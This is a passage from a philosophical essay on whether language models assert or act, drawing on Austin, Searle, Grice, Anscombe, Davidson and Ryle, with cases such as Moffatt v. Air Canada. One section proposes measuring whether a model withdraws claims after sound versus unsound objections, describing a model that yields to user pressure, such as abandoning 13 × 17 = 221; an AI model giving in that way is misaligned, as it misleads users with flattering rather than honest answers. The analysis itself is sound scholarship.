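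Several philosophers conclude that chatbots assert nothing. Sambrotta proposes the term "degenerate speech acts" for outputs that have the form of an assertion but no one to take on its commitments. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye go further in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, arguing that the outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions, although readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau points out that a model can refer to the right thing and still say something false about it, so he turns to commitment and accountability.

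Almotahari argues that chatbots can't assert anything because they can't cooperate. On his account, people pass on knowledge by assertion as part of a joint activity, and a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint activity ought to return it. I owe you an apology or an explanation if I walk off while you are in the middle of a sentence, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for me.

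But I might owe the chatbot nothing for a different reason. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to something that disrespect can harm. His definition of the disposition doesn't require this vulnerability, so a machine could weigh my aims carefully and still not be harmed when I closed the tab. He would answer that such a disposition does not play the role that respect plays between people. The conclusion then depends heavily on his technical use of "assertion", which he explicitly reserves for this cooperative way of passing on knowledge. He accepts that models may pass on knowledge in other ways, as clocks and animal signals do.

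Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues from causation, and his example is also about rain. In church records from Murcia in Spain between 1600 and 1836, a day was 71% more likely to bring rain if the church had held prayers for it within the past month. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains this, because it led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. On that explanation,

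P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

where do(prayer) means that someone makes the prayer happen regardless of the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl holds that no system can learn the second fact from correlations alone unless it starts with some causal assumptions. Tiehen takes language models to be systems without such assumptions, and so without any understanding of causes. He then argues that they can't understand beliefs or intentions, which we understand by what they cause. But to assert something, he thinks, a speaker has to intend to cause a belief in her listener by getting the listener to recognise that very intention. A model can't form an intention with that content, so it can't assert.

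The argument is weak where it compares a model's training text to a table of prayers and rainfall, because the text includes people's explanations of what causes what and reports of experiments in which someone did intervene. Tiehen grants that Pearl's claim is controversial and that models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other minds. He attributes their performance to a different mechanism from the human one. His condition on intentions may also be too demanding. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. The child communicates well, though she can hardly intend her mother to recognize her intention.

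Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn also doubt that chatbots assert. Tiehen reports that they argue from models' inability to form intentions, while Sambrotta says they emphasize two conditions: an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and other people must be able to sanction the asserter. The second condition is close to what was missing when the chatbot took Alice's place. Sambrotta argued in a 2023 paper that we can't hold machines responsible because they can't appreciate punishment or reward as such. That requirement may be too strong, since some sanctions are part of the conversation itself. The villagers in the fable punish the boy who cried wolf by no longer believing him, which works because he needs them to believe him. Users can also stop believing a chatbot, but the company that sells it bears the loss.

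### One conversation with Claude

Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet against Brandom's standard in November 2025. The test was a single conversation with three prompts, published in a student philosophy journal, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how models generally behave.

He first asked for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read four commitments in the answer: adults should be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can provide "genuine comfort", they carry risks such as dependency, and governments should therefore regulate rather than ban them.

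The second prompt, a request to reconsider, used stronger terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that companies might exploit people's loneliness, but treated this as a reason for stricter regulation and pointed out that we regulate social media without banning it. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate their users, the users' choices are less free, so Claude's appeal to freedom should have carried less weight. Claude did not revise that appeal or explain why exploitation called only for regulation.

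In the third prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude acknowledged the conflict with its earlier claims and wrote that a ban would become more defensible if the harm was severe and widespread. But it kept its answer conditional and never said in its own voice that the claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how someone ought to revise a view without quite revising its own.

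His complaint about the second answer is fair, but he reads too much into the third. A careful person who had not seen the studies would also say "if". The finding undermines the further assumption that the comfort does users good overall, but it doesn't show that the claim about comfort was false, since something can both comfort and harm people, as alcohol often does.

Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have done no better. He replies that people belong to a practice in which others can remind them of what they said and hold them to it, whereas the continuity in Claude's commitments comes mostly from readers. This is a good reply, but it makes Claude's three answers much less important, because even if Claude had explicitly withdrawn the claim about comfort, we would still have to ask whether the withdrawal bound it to anything afterwards.

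### Who answers for a false reason

It is easy to train a model to write "I was wrong". A real retraction also gives up whatever depended on the withdrawn claim, and it should depend on how good the objection was. A researcher could test this by raising sound and unsound objections to a model's claims and calculating

P(withdraws | sound objection) − P(withdraws | unsound objection)

Suppose a model withdraws its claim after 90% of the sound objections and 85% of the unsound ones. The difference is only 5 percentage points, so the model is mostly giving in to pressure. A model that gives up 13 × 17 = 221 because a user insists on 231 doesn't stand behind the equation. A large difference would show that the model's claims respond to reasons during a conversation, but a user may need to hold someone to a claim long after it ends.

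Memory across conversations would help a chatbot answer for its claims. If it keeps a record of what it told Bob on Monday, he can raise the claim on Friday, and the chatbot can defend it or take it back. But memory doesn't create the commitment. A person who forgets a promise is still bound by it, because others can remember it for her. It is also not obvious whose memory should count. The same model might tell Bob that it will rain and tell Carol a minute later that it won't, and its developer might replace it the following month. The developer lasts through these changes, so it is a better candidate to hold accountable than the model's weights or a single conversation.

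Liability also requires someone to make good the harm that a false claim causes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision fits the idea that an airline speaks through its chatbot, but liability alone does not make anything a speaker, since a dog's owner may also have to pay when the dog bites someone.

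Professionals who pass on a model's claims usually have to answer for them as their own. A judge fined the New York lawyers who filed cases that ChatGPT had invented. Sambrotta reports in a 2023 paper that *Nature* and the Committee on Publication Ethics do not accept ChatGPT as an author because it "cannot take responsibility" for its output, so the human authors must. Someone who privately asks a general-purpose chatbot about a medicine is in a weaker position, because the provider has probably warned her that answers may be wrong, and she may well suffer the consequences of a mistake herself. Muhammad recommends that institutions use models' explanations to support decisions in high-stakes settings, and leave the justification to people who can be bound by it.

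A false reason can also do harm when the decision was defensible. Under US credit rules, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons, or tell her she can ask for them, and those reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. A lender that asked a language model for a plausible explanation and sent it to the applicant would be answerable for a claim about what caused the decision, and would not be entitled to that claim unless it had checked.

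## What a theory of speech and a theory of action each explain

When a lender writes "We refuse your application", the lender is refusing the application by writing the sentence, not reporting an earlier refusal. The next sentence, which gives the reason, is a claim about the past and may be false. A theory of speech has to explain what the lender does with each sentence and how each can go wrong. A theory of action has to cover things that no one can do just by writing, such as carrying a cup across a room. Philosophers at Oxford laid much of the groundwork for both theories in the 1950s. It is not obvious that speech and action are separate subjects.

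### What someone does in saying something

J. L. Austin used the term "performatives" for sentences like the lender's refusal. In the lectures that became *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he asked what they need in order to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives examples of how they fail. A passer-by who stands in front of the QEII and declares it the *Noam Chomsky* has not named the ship, because she has no authority over it. Austin called this a misfire. If I promise to meet you for lunch without intending to turn up, I have still made a promise, but an insincere one, which he called an abuse.

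Austin divided utterances into three layers, a division that later work treats as more or less canonical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). Suppose a manager tells an employee, "You'll be more punctual in the future." The locutionary act is uttering a sentence with that meaning. The illocutionary act is what she does in uttering it, which might be predicting, ordering or threatening. The perlocutionary act is what she brings about by uttering it, such as frightening him into buying an alarm clock. A rough test for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts is whether she can perform the act by saying "I hereby" do it. She can order him to be punctual by saying "I hereby order you to", but she can't frighten him by saying "I hereby frighten you."

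An utterance's illocutionary force is the kind of act a speaker performs with it, such as asserting, asking or ordering. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" have the same content, that the door is shut, but differ in force. An utterance can also have content without force. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining", and it happens to be raining outside. She has said something true without asserting it. So a true sentence on a screen doesn't show that anyone or anything has asserted it.

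In 1969, Austin's student John Searle set out conditions for performing a speech act successfully. For promises and assertions, they are roughly these:

| Condition | Promise | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Something the speaker will do | Any claim |
| Preparatory | The listener would like her to do it, and it isn't obvious that she would do it anyway | She has evidence for the claim, and it isn't obvious that the listener knows it already |
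| Sincerity | She intends to do it | She believes it |
| Essential | Her words count as taking on an obligation to do it | Her words count as an undertaking that the claim is true |

A liar breaks the sincerity condition but still makes an assertion. The evidence condition brings justification into the account by making "How do you know?" a fair reply to an assertion. That question is not a fair reply to a conjecture, even though an assertion and a conjecture with the same content are true in the same circumstances.

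Paul Grice approached meaning through the speaker's intentions. On his 1957 account, a speaker means something by an utterance only if she intends three things:

1. that her listener come to believe something, or respond in some other way;
2. that the listener recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition be part of why the listener responds.

The last condition separates meaning something from just showing it. To adapt an example of Grice's, if I leave a photograph of your dented car on your desk, you will believe that the car has a dent whatever you think I intended. If I leave a drawing of the dent, you will believe it only because you take me to be telling you something. So on Grice's account, only the drawing can mean that your car has a dent.

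### What someone is doing, and why

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe asks what makes an action intentional. The word "intention" has several uses. In the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the writer intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, is typing intentionally, and is doing so with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence. Anscombe takes intentional action as basic and proposes that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it.

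The question "Why?" does not apply if the person didn't know what she was doing. If someone asks why I am standing on his hosepipe and I say "I didn't know I was", I have rejected the question rather than given a reason. The question also fails to apply if I know what I am doing only by observation, as when I notice my leg jerk after a doctor taps my knee. When it does apply, each answer tends to redescribe the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) summarises her case of a man moving his arm up and down. He is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing the house's supply. When planning, he would have gone through these steps in reverse, from the supply to the pump to his arm. An action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. With a single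 blow, Oedipus intentionally struck the man in front of him but unintentionally struck his father.

Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions without observation, as a man pumping water knows that he is pumping without watching his arm. Frey (2016), in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, notes that many philosophers deny that intentional action requires such knowledge. Donald Davidson supplied the best-known counterexample, in which a man presses hard on his pen, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it does, he has made it intentionally. He still knows, without looking, that he is writing and trying to make copies. Intentional action may need only this weaker sort of knowledge, which no one has shown that a thermostat has.

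Intentions and predictions also call for different kinds of reasons. Suppose a student says "I'm going to fail this exam." If she is predicting, her reason will be evidence, such as not having opened the textbook. If she has decided to fail, perhaps to get out of a degree she hates, her reason will be what makes failing attractive to her. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* notes that such a reason is not, on the face of it, evidence that she will fail. So a listener can't tell what would justify her remark until he knows whether she is making a prediction or stating an intention.

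Anscombe's question brings out the reasons someone could give for an action, but a person often has several, and something more is needed to identify the one she acted on. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that she acted on the reason that caused her action. For him, a reason consists of a pro-attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that the action would satisfy it. For example, a man comes home and flips the switch because he wants light and believes that flipping it will provide some. He also alerts a burglar, but not intentionally, because he had no desire and belief that favoured alerting one.

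Davidson's claim that reasons are causes was unfashionable at the time. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many of his contemporaries denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gave a cause of his kneeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, his main argument was that only causation could explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. For example, if the Chancellor had two reasons for taxing sugary drinks but acted on only one, the reason she acted on was the one that caused her to do it.

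But a reason can cause the movement it favours without the person acting for that reason. In a later essay, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. He had a reason to let go, and it caused his hands to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that reasons have to cause actions in the right way, and he despaired of saying what the right way was. Philosophers met the same difficulty with beliefs, in the case of the man who saw Sylvia and spilled his tea. It would arise for a robot too. If an engineer found a state that looked like a desire to put down a cup, and showed that it made the gripper open, the engineer would still have to rule out that it had done so in the wrong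 way, as the climber's desire did.

### The shopper and the detective

One of Anscombe's examples has become the standard way to compare saying with doing. A man goes shopping with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. At the till, the two lists may match word for word. But if the wife's list says "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the shopping, and the man can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective's record says "butter" for the same basket, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should fix it by changing the word.

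Anscombe contrasted mistakes in performance, like the shopper's, with mistakes in judgment, like the detective's. Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually understand her contrast in terms of direction of fit. The detective's words have to fit the world, as assertions, predictions and beliefs do. The shopper, like anyone carrying out an order, a promise or an intention, has to make the world fit the words.

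Direction of fit does not separate speech from action, because speech can have either direction. The wife's list, an order and a written promise are all meant to guide action, and a language model can write a shopping list as easily as a record of what someone bought. A model can also make mistakes that the two-list example leaves out. If a user asks for a list of ingredients for lasagne and the model omits the pasta, she can buy everything on the list and still be unable to make lasagne. The mistake is then in the list, even though the list was meant to guide her shopping.

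The model can't put the wrong thing in the basket by writing. That matters because people can undo words in ways they can't undo deeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this point from Marina Sbisà. If I made a claim on Monday, I may be able to retract it on Wednesday, so that it no longer binds me. If I punched someone on Monday, I can apologise and make amends, but I can't withdraw the punch. Some deeds can be reversed, since a shopper can usually take the margarine back, but a robot that has spilled the coffee can only clean it up.

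### An argument for two theories

These contrasts suggest an argument for assigning language models and robots to different theories:

1. A theory of action applies to whatever perceives its surroundings, moves, and succeeds or fails by changing the world, and to nothing else.
2. A robot that carries cups does all of this.
3. A text-only language model does none of it, and only produces utterances.
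4. A theory of speech applies to whatever produces utterances.
5. So a text-only model falls under a theory of speech, and a robot falls under a theory of action.

This account is a reconstruction from several debates, not one author's doctrine. Austin, Anscombe and Davidson wrote decades before language models and would have disputed parts of it.

The account of what a theory of action applies to is too broad, because it includes automatic doors. An automatic door detects people, moves, and fails if it stays shut, but no one thinks it opens for a reason. Computer scientists tend not to mind this breadth. Kibble's *Communication Breakdown?* cites a leading AI textbook that counts as a rational agent anything that perceives and acts so as to do as well as it can by some measure. The textbook's simplest agents follow if-then rules, as the door does, and its more advanced ones pursue goals or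 weigh one outcome against another. This is a sensible way to classify machines, but Anscombe and Davidson were trying to explain the narrower case of acting for a reason.

Davidson's own standard for intentional action would exclude most robots. He held that an intentional action must make sense in light of the agent's beliefs and desires, and that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Kibble reports his view that a drone attacks a target because of what its designers and operators want, not because of any desire of its own. If Davidson is right, a theory of intentional action can't apply to a robot until it can talk, so the argument can't treat speech and action separately.

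Requiring an agent to move is too strict, since someone adding up a bill in her head is acting intentionally, and so is a child keeping still during hide-and-seek. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, object more generally. They think that agency emerges from social interaction rather than belonging to an individual, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal or technical setting. They also warn that describing AI models as agents may help companies shift blame onto the models. This is a good reason not to use a list of a robot's features to decide who is responsible. But whether the coffee stayed in the cup does not vary with the observer, and we need some theory of how a system keeps it there even if we decide that the system is no more an agent than the door is.

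### Speaking as a way of acting

Austin argued in his lectures that people do things in speaking. A lender, for example, can ruin someone's plans with one sentence. Austin would therefore have objected to the word "only" in the claim that a language model only produces utterances. For Grice, to mean something is to intend to produce an effect. Anscombe's question "Why?" applies to remarks as readily as to pumping water, as in "Why did you tell her that?" If they are right, a theory of speech is one part of a theory of action, and a model that really speaks also acts.

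McGinn, in *Is Speaking Acting?*, thinks that this approach to language is an error. He first argues that if asserting were an intentional action, a speaker would have to intend to assert, but most speakers don't have the concept of assertion. He then imagines a community that produces sentences by reflex, with no aim beyond passing the time. Their sentences would still have grammar and meaning, so he thinks we would still call it speech, even if it were rather pointless. He concludes that speaking is uttering words one understands, and that what people go on to do with the words is a separate matter.

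Anscombe's idea that actions are intentional under some descriptions and not others answers the first argument. A woman who tells her neighbour that the bus has gone needn't think of this as an assertion, but she intends to tell him, and telling someone something is what philosophers call asserting. The reflexive community is harder to dismiss. If McGinn is right about it, a language model might produce speech without acting, as the argument for two theories requires. But the theory of speech would then have to be a theory of grammar and meaning. It could not explain why anyone may ask a speaker to back up what she says, since that depends on what she has done in saying it. McGinn's speakers also understand their words, and it is disputed whether models do.

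A better line separates acts that words can complete from acts that they can't. In the right circumstances, people can promise, resign or refuse a loan by saying that they do, but no one can lose ten pounds or carry a cup that way. One could therefore limit the argument to the claim that if a text-only model acts, it performs acts that words can complete. A robot needs more than words, because it also has to perceive and control what happens. Even this line depends on where the text goes, since a program can execute a model's output as a command.

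It also matters which unit of a model's output we call an act. Castelle (2026), in *Is Language Social Action?*, points out that the agents in older social simulations chose from short menus, such as whether to cooperate or defect, whereas a language model repeatedly picks the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The number of possible sequences of just 20 tokens is therefore

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

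Even if most possible sequences of tokens are gibberish, no one could have listed the sensible ones in advance. But producing a single token is unlikely to count as an action. If someone asks why a model wrote "the", we can explain how it calculated the probabilities, but there is unlikely to be a reason in Anscombe's sense. This isn't specific to models, since people don't have a reason for each movement of the tongue either. If Anscombe's question applies to a model at all, it applies to something larger than a token, such as recommending an earlier train.

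### Speech acts as a programming language

Long before large language models existed, computer scientists took literally the idea that speech is action. In 1979, Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault noticed that Searle's conditions resemble the way planning programs represent actions. A planning program stores what must be true before each action and what will be true afterwards, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. The action "open the valve", for example, requires a closed valve and results in an open one. Cohen and Perrault defined informing and requesting in the same format, so that a program could plan to say something just as it could plan to open a valve.

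Later designers built communication languages for software agents on this basis. The most ambitious, according to Kibble, came from a standards body called FIPA. Suppose that a weather program i wants to tell a sprinkler program j that it will rain, and call this claim p. In simplified form, FIPA's definition of informing is

before: i believes p, and i does not believe that j already has a view on p

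intended effect: j believes p

The sprinkler program has its own information and may not treat the weather program as reliable. The weather program can't look inside it to check whether the message worked, or whether it already held a belief about the weather. Cohen and Perrault tried to avoid this problem by having informing change only what the listener believes about the speaker's beliefs, but Kibble points out that the speaker can't guarantee this change either. Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts applies here, since a speaker can more or less inform a listener on her own but needs his help to convince him.

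In practice, FIPA advised developers to rely on fixed protocols that specified which messages could follow which, and described working directly from the definitions as "an extremely ambitious undertaking". The programs also had limited ability to give reasons. Kibble finds that in one of the formal systems that grew out of Cohen and Perrault's work, a receiver could accept or reject a message but could not challenge it on specific grounds, and the sender could not argue back. Language models, by contrast, can argue back at any length, but no one has written in a record of what they believe or intend, so it is an open question whether anything in them meets Searle's sincerity condition.

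### Conversation without word meanings

*LLMs and the Human Condition* (Wallis, 2024) offers a model of conversation that would make such records unnecessary, for people as well as machines. Its example is a transcript of a real conversation in which a child tells his mother that he's hungry. She asks whether he did a good job of his geography homework. He says yes and asks what there is to eat, and she asks him for the capital of Brazil. He tries Rio de Janeiro, corrects it to Brasília and asks again if he can eat. After several more turns, she offers him cereal. Any English speaker can follow this easily, although for most of the conversation nothing the mother says overlaps in meaning with what the child says.

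One explanation of an exchange between a hungry child and his mother is that each works out what the other believes and wants. Wallis thinks they seldom need to. In his model, a speaker has a catalogue of practices she knows how to take part in, such as getting something to eat or checking homework, and at any moment one of them is under way. She predicts what the other person will do by remembering how the practice usually goes. If he does something that doesn't fit, she looks for another practice that his action would start. The child's hunger starts the practice of getting food, but his mother's reply fits the practice of checking homework, so he has to decide which practice to follow, and that practice supplies his words.

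Wallis thinks language models do something similar. Most of what people write describes practices, so a model given "I'm hungry" selects the practice of a mother feeding a child and fills it in from the prompt. If the prompt mentions that the child likes cereal, the model may well write "want some cereal?" He explains how he gets his own lunch in much the same way. He goes to the fridge because he is hungry, seeing a packet of gnocchi gives him the idea of cooking it, and the pan and the tap guide what he does next. He does not need to form a plan. If this is right, talking and making lunch do not need separate theories.

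The model explains well why a reply fits the conversation, but less well why one fitting reply is better than another. If a user asks why 221 is not prime, the practice of answering maths questions predicts that some factors will come next, but 13 × 17 and 11 × 21 fit that practice equally well, and only the first is correct. Wallis allows that people sometimes reason with symbols as well as following practices, and this looks like a case where they have to. His proposal is also a sketch with no experimental support, so it shows at most that much of conversation could work this way. Even if speech and action share a mechanism, their results differ. The child's practice ends with a bowl of cereal, but a language model writing the mother's lines can complete the conversation without the child being fed.

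### Whether either theory applies

Some philosophers would reject the argument for two theories because they think a language model falls under neither. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window," where "bat" could mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. She believes the thing in the window is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is the sports equipment and takes her to be saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention, rather than the context, determined what she said, even though every listener had good grounds for a different interpretation.

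They then extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else under other conventions, so something has to determine which conventions apply when someone uses it. If Sita says that there is something in the boot, her intention determines whether she is speaking British or Canadian English, and so whether she means part of a car or a shoe. She can't intend just anything, since in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car. But on their view there has to be some intention, and a model has none, so its sentences have no literal meaning.

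The bat example is persuasive about Sita, but it is less clear that only an intention could separate the two meanings of "bat". A model that mentions a bat while writing about a cricket match will go on to describe the handle, not the wings, and if a user asks which kind of bat it was, the model will normally give the answer that fits. Something in the network therefore separates the two meanings before anyone asks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this is a disposition to produce further strings, which also need interpreting. But a sceptic could say the same of Sita's brain, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then have to explain why her states count as intentions and the network's do not.

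Leighton examines a related argument that models lack linguistic competence because such competence requires communicative intentions, which models don't have. He thinks the argument gains some of its appeal from confusing Grice's communicative intentions with ordinary plans, such as intending to finish a paper tonight, and with what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. A map is about a city, for example, but has no intentions. He also doubts that all human speech meets Grice's conditions. A judge's "I hereby sentence you" takes effect because of her office, and a neighbour who says "How's it going?" may not be trying to make anyone believe anything.

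According to Leighton, whether a model takes part in language depends on which framework we choose. Grice requires nested intentions, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor require reliable causal links to the things the model writes about, Ruth Millikan requires states with the right biological function, and Brandom requires a place in a practice of inference and correction. Leighton thinks we should add one of these requirements only when it helps to explain something, rather than treat any of them as a condition for language in general. We don't need Grice's intentions to explain how a user finds the right gate from a chatbot's answer, but we probably need them to explain why being lied to is worse than reading a faulty sign.

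This is sensible, but it weakens the argument for two theories. That argument assumed that a theory of speech applies to whatever produces utterances, and the microphone test shows that this is false on Grice's theory and on Searle's. A text-only model would then fall under a theory of speech only in a looser sense, in which we can ask what its sentences mean, what follows from them and whether they are true. The choice between Anscombe and Davidson matters less for a robot. They disagree about what would make its movements intentional, but a robot that meets neither's conditions still has to grip the cup, notice when it tilts and correct the tilt in time.

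## Knowing how to do something and knowing what to say about it

Someone could know every fact in a manual on carrying cups and still spill the coffee. Gilbert Ryle (1945) made the general point in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all, yet he may still play badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

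### Ryle's regress

Ryle was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that people act intelligently by first considering some truth and then acting on it. Philosophers disagree about exactly how his argument runs. In a form close to one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, it has four premises:

1. When someone does something intelligently, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
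2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact about it.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must first consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.

Suppose a chess player makes a good move. The first two premises imply that she uses her knowledge of some fact, such as that it is risky to bring the queen out early. The third implies that she must first consider this fact. But she knows thousands of facts about chess, and picking out the relevant one also takes intelligence. So she must first consider another fact, about which facts to consider, and another before that, and so on without end, which means she could never make a move. People do make good moves, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

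He used a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to show the same problem in reasoning. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and writes it down, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises of this kind won't help him, because he lacks the ability to infer a conclusion from premises.

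In 1975, Carl Ginet replied by rejecting the third premise. I know that I can open a door by turning the knob and pushing, and I use this knowledge whenever I leave the room, usually without thinking about it. This seems clearly right, and it stops the regress without rejecting the second premise.

Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that Ginet's reply misses what Ryle wanted to explain, which was why some actions are intelligent and others stupid. Someone may know that she could open the door by turning the knob, by kicking it or by ordering a subordinate to do it. Knowing this doesn't explain why she sensibly chooses the knob, and she may still twist it so hard that it comes off. The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that automatic mechanisms apply a person's knowledge to the situation. Small replies that these mechanisms would then be doing the part that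 takes intelligence. This is a good objection to the claim that knowledge of facts explains skill by itself. But Ryle's account has a similar gap, since calling the choice an exercise of ability doesn't explain how she makes it either.

### Knowing a fact in a practical way

The modern defence of the second premise comes from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*. On their analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way of riding, w, such that

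- Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she thinks of w under a practical mode of presentation.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Stanley and Williamson give the example of a man who looks into a mirror, takes it for a window and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. He knows that "that man's" trousers are on fire, but he doesn't yet think of the man as himself, so he doesn't reach for water. They think a person can likewise think of a way of riding a bicycle under different modes of presentation, and that only one of these puts the person in a position to ride.

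They need this condition because of cases like this one. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The instructor is right, and the beginner believes her. The beginner now knows that this is a way for her to swim, but she may drown if she jumps in. Stanley later suggested that she knows only how she could swim after training, and that she needs to know how she can swim as she is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ephraim Glick's reply, in which a skilled swimmer named Mary loses her memory of how to swim but nothing else about her body changes. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim now, but she would still sink.

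The account therefore depends largely on the practical mode of presentation, and critics complain that no one has explained this mode without assuming the know-how it was supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese has made the most helpful attempt, by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations that the machine can already perform. Similarly, someone thinks of swimming practically if she represents it as a series of movements that her body can already carry out. This is clearer, but it makes the ability to swim a condition of having the thought, which is a large part of what Ryle wanted. Julia Tanney raises a further objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. If Hannah has to think of the way under the right mode, Tanney asks what explains her getting the mode right, and the regress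 seems likely to start again.

Stanley replies in *Know How* (2011) that the view looks odd only if we assume that knowing a fact means contemplating it, when it may be a state that directly guides action. That is a fair point about knowing facts, but he and his allies still have to concede that someone can know the relevant fact in the ordinary way, by hearing it from a reliable teacher, without knowing how to swim.

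Their opponents have to make concessions too. People often use knowledge of facts without rehearsing it, as Ginet showed, and they sometimes learn how to do something by reading a manual. Also, being able to do something isn't enough for knowing how to do it. In an example of Katherine Hawley's, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but Susie absent-mindedly taps the packet whenever she smokes, and the tapping annoys him. She can reliably annoy Joe, but she doesn't know how to, because she doesn't realize that the tapping is what bothers him.

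Both sides agree that someone who has only read about swimming lacks something that a swimmer has, but they disagree about whether to call it a kind of factual knowledge. Counting the true sentences about swimming that a text-trained model can produce therefore cannot settle whether it knows how to swim.

### Riding a bicycle

Cycling is a good test because the relevant fact is so exact. When a cyclist rides round a bend at a steady speed, the ground pushes the bicycle upwards with a force mg, which balances its weight, and sideways with a force mv²/r, which bends its path. Here m is the mass of bicycle and rider, v the speed, r the radius of the bend and g the acceleration due to gravity. The bicycle will hold its lean if these two forces combine into a single push along the line from the tyres to the centre of mass. The angle θ between that line and the vertical therefore satisfies

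tan θ = (mv²/r) / (mg) = v² / (gr)

At 5 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 10 metres, tan θ is 25 / (9.8 × 10), or about 0.26, so θ is about 14 degrees. At twice the speed it would be about 46 degrees, and the tyres would probably slide.

A language model can state this formula, derive it and work out the angle for any bend a user describes. Most cyclists can't do any of this, but they lean at about 14 degrees when they ride round such a bend at that speed.

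The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the example famous in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He was interested in how a cyclist stays upright, which she does by steering towards the side she is falling to. Rearranging the formula gives the curve she needs:

1/r = g tan θ / v²

If a cyclist is tipping by 5 degrees at 5 metres per second, steering round a curve with a radius of about 29 metres will keep her from falling. At half the speed, the radius has to be about 7 metres. Polanyi pointed out that cyclists generally don't know the rule behind these figures, and that learning it would not teach anyone to ride. No one could do the calculation in time, and the rule leaves out other things that matter when riding a bicycle.

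The fact that a cyclist conforms to the formula doesn't show that she knows it, even unconsciously. Many bicycles, when pushed and released, will steer into a fall and stay up for a while without a rider, so they conform to the formula without knowing anything.

Riders can also be wrong about what they do. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebar slightly to the right, which is called countersteering. The wheels move to the right from under her, so she begins to lean left, and she then turns the bar left to follow the bend. Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles before he made aeroplanes, said he had asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left and none gave him the full facts at first. Nearly all said they turned the bar to the left.

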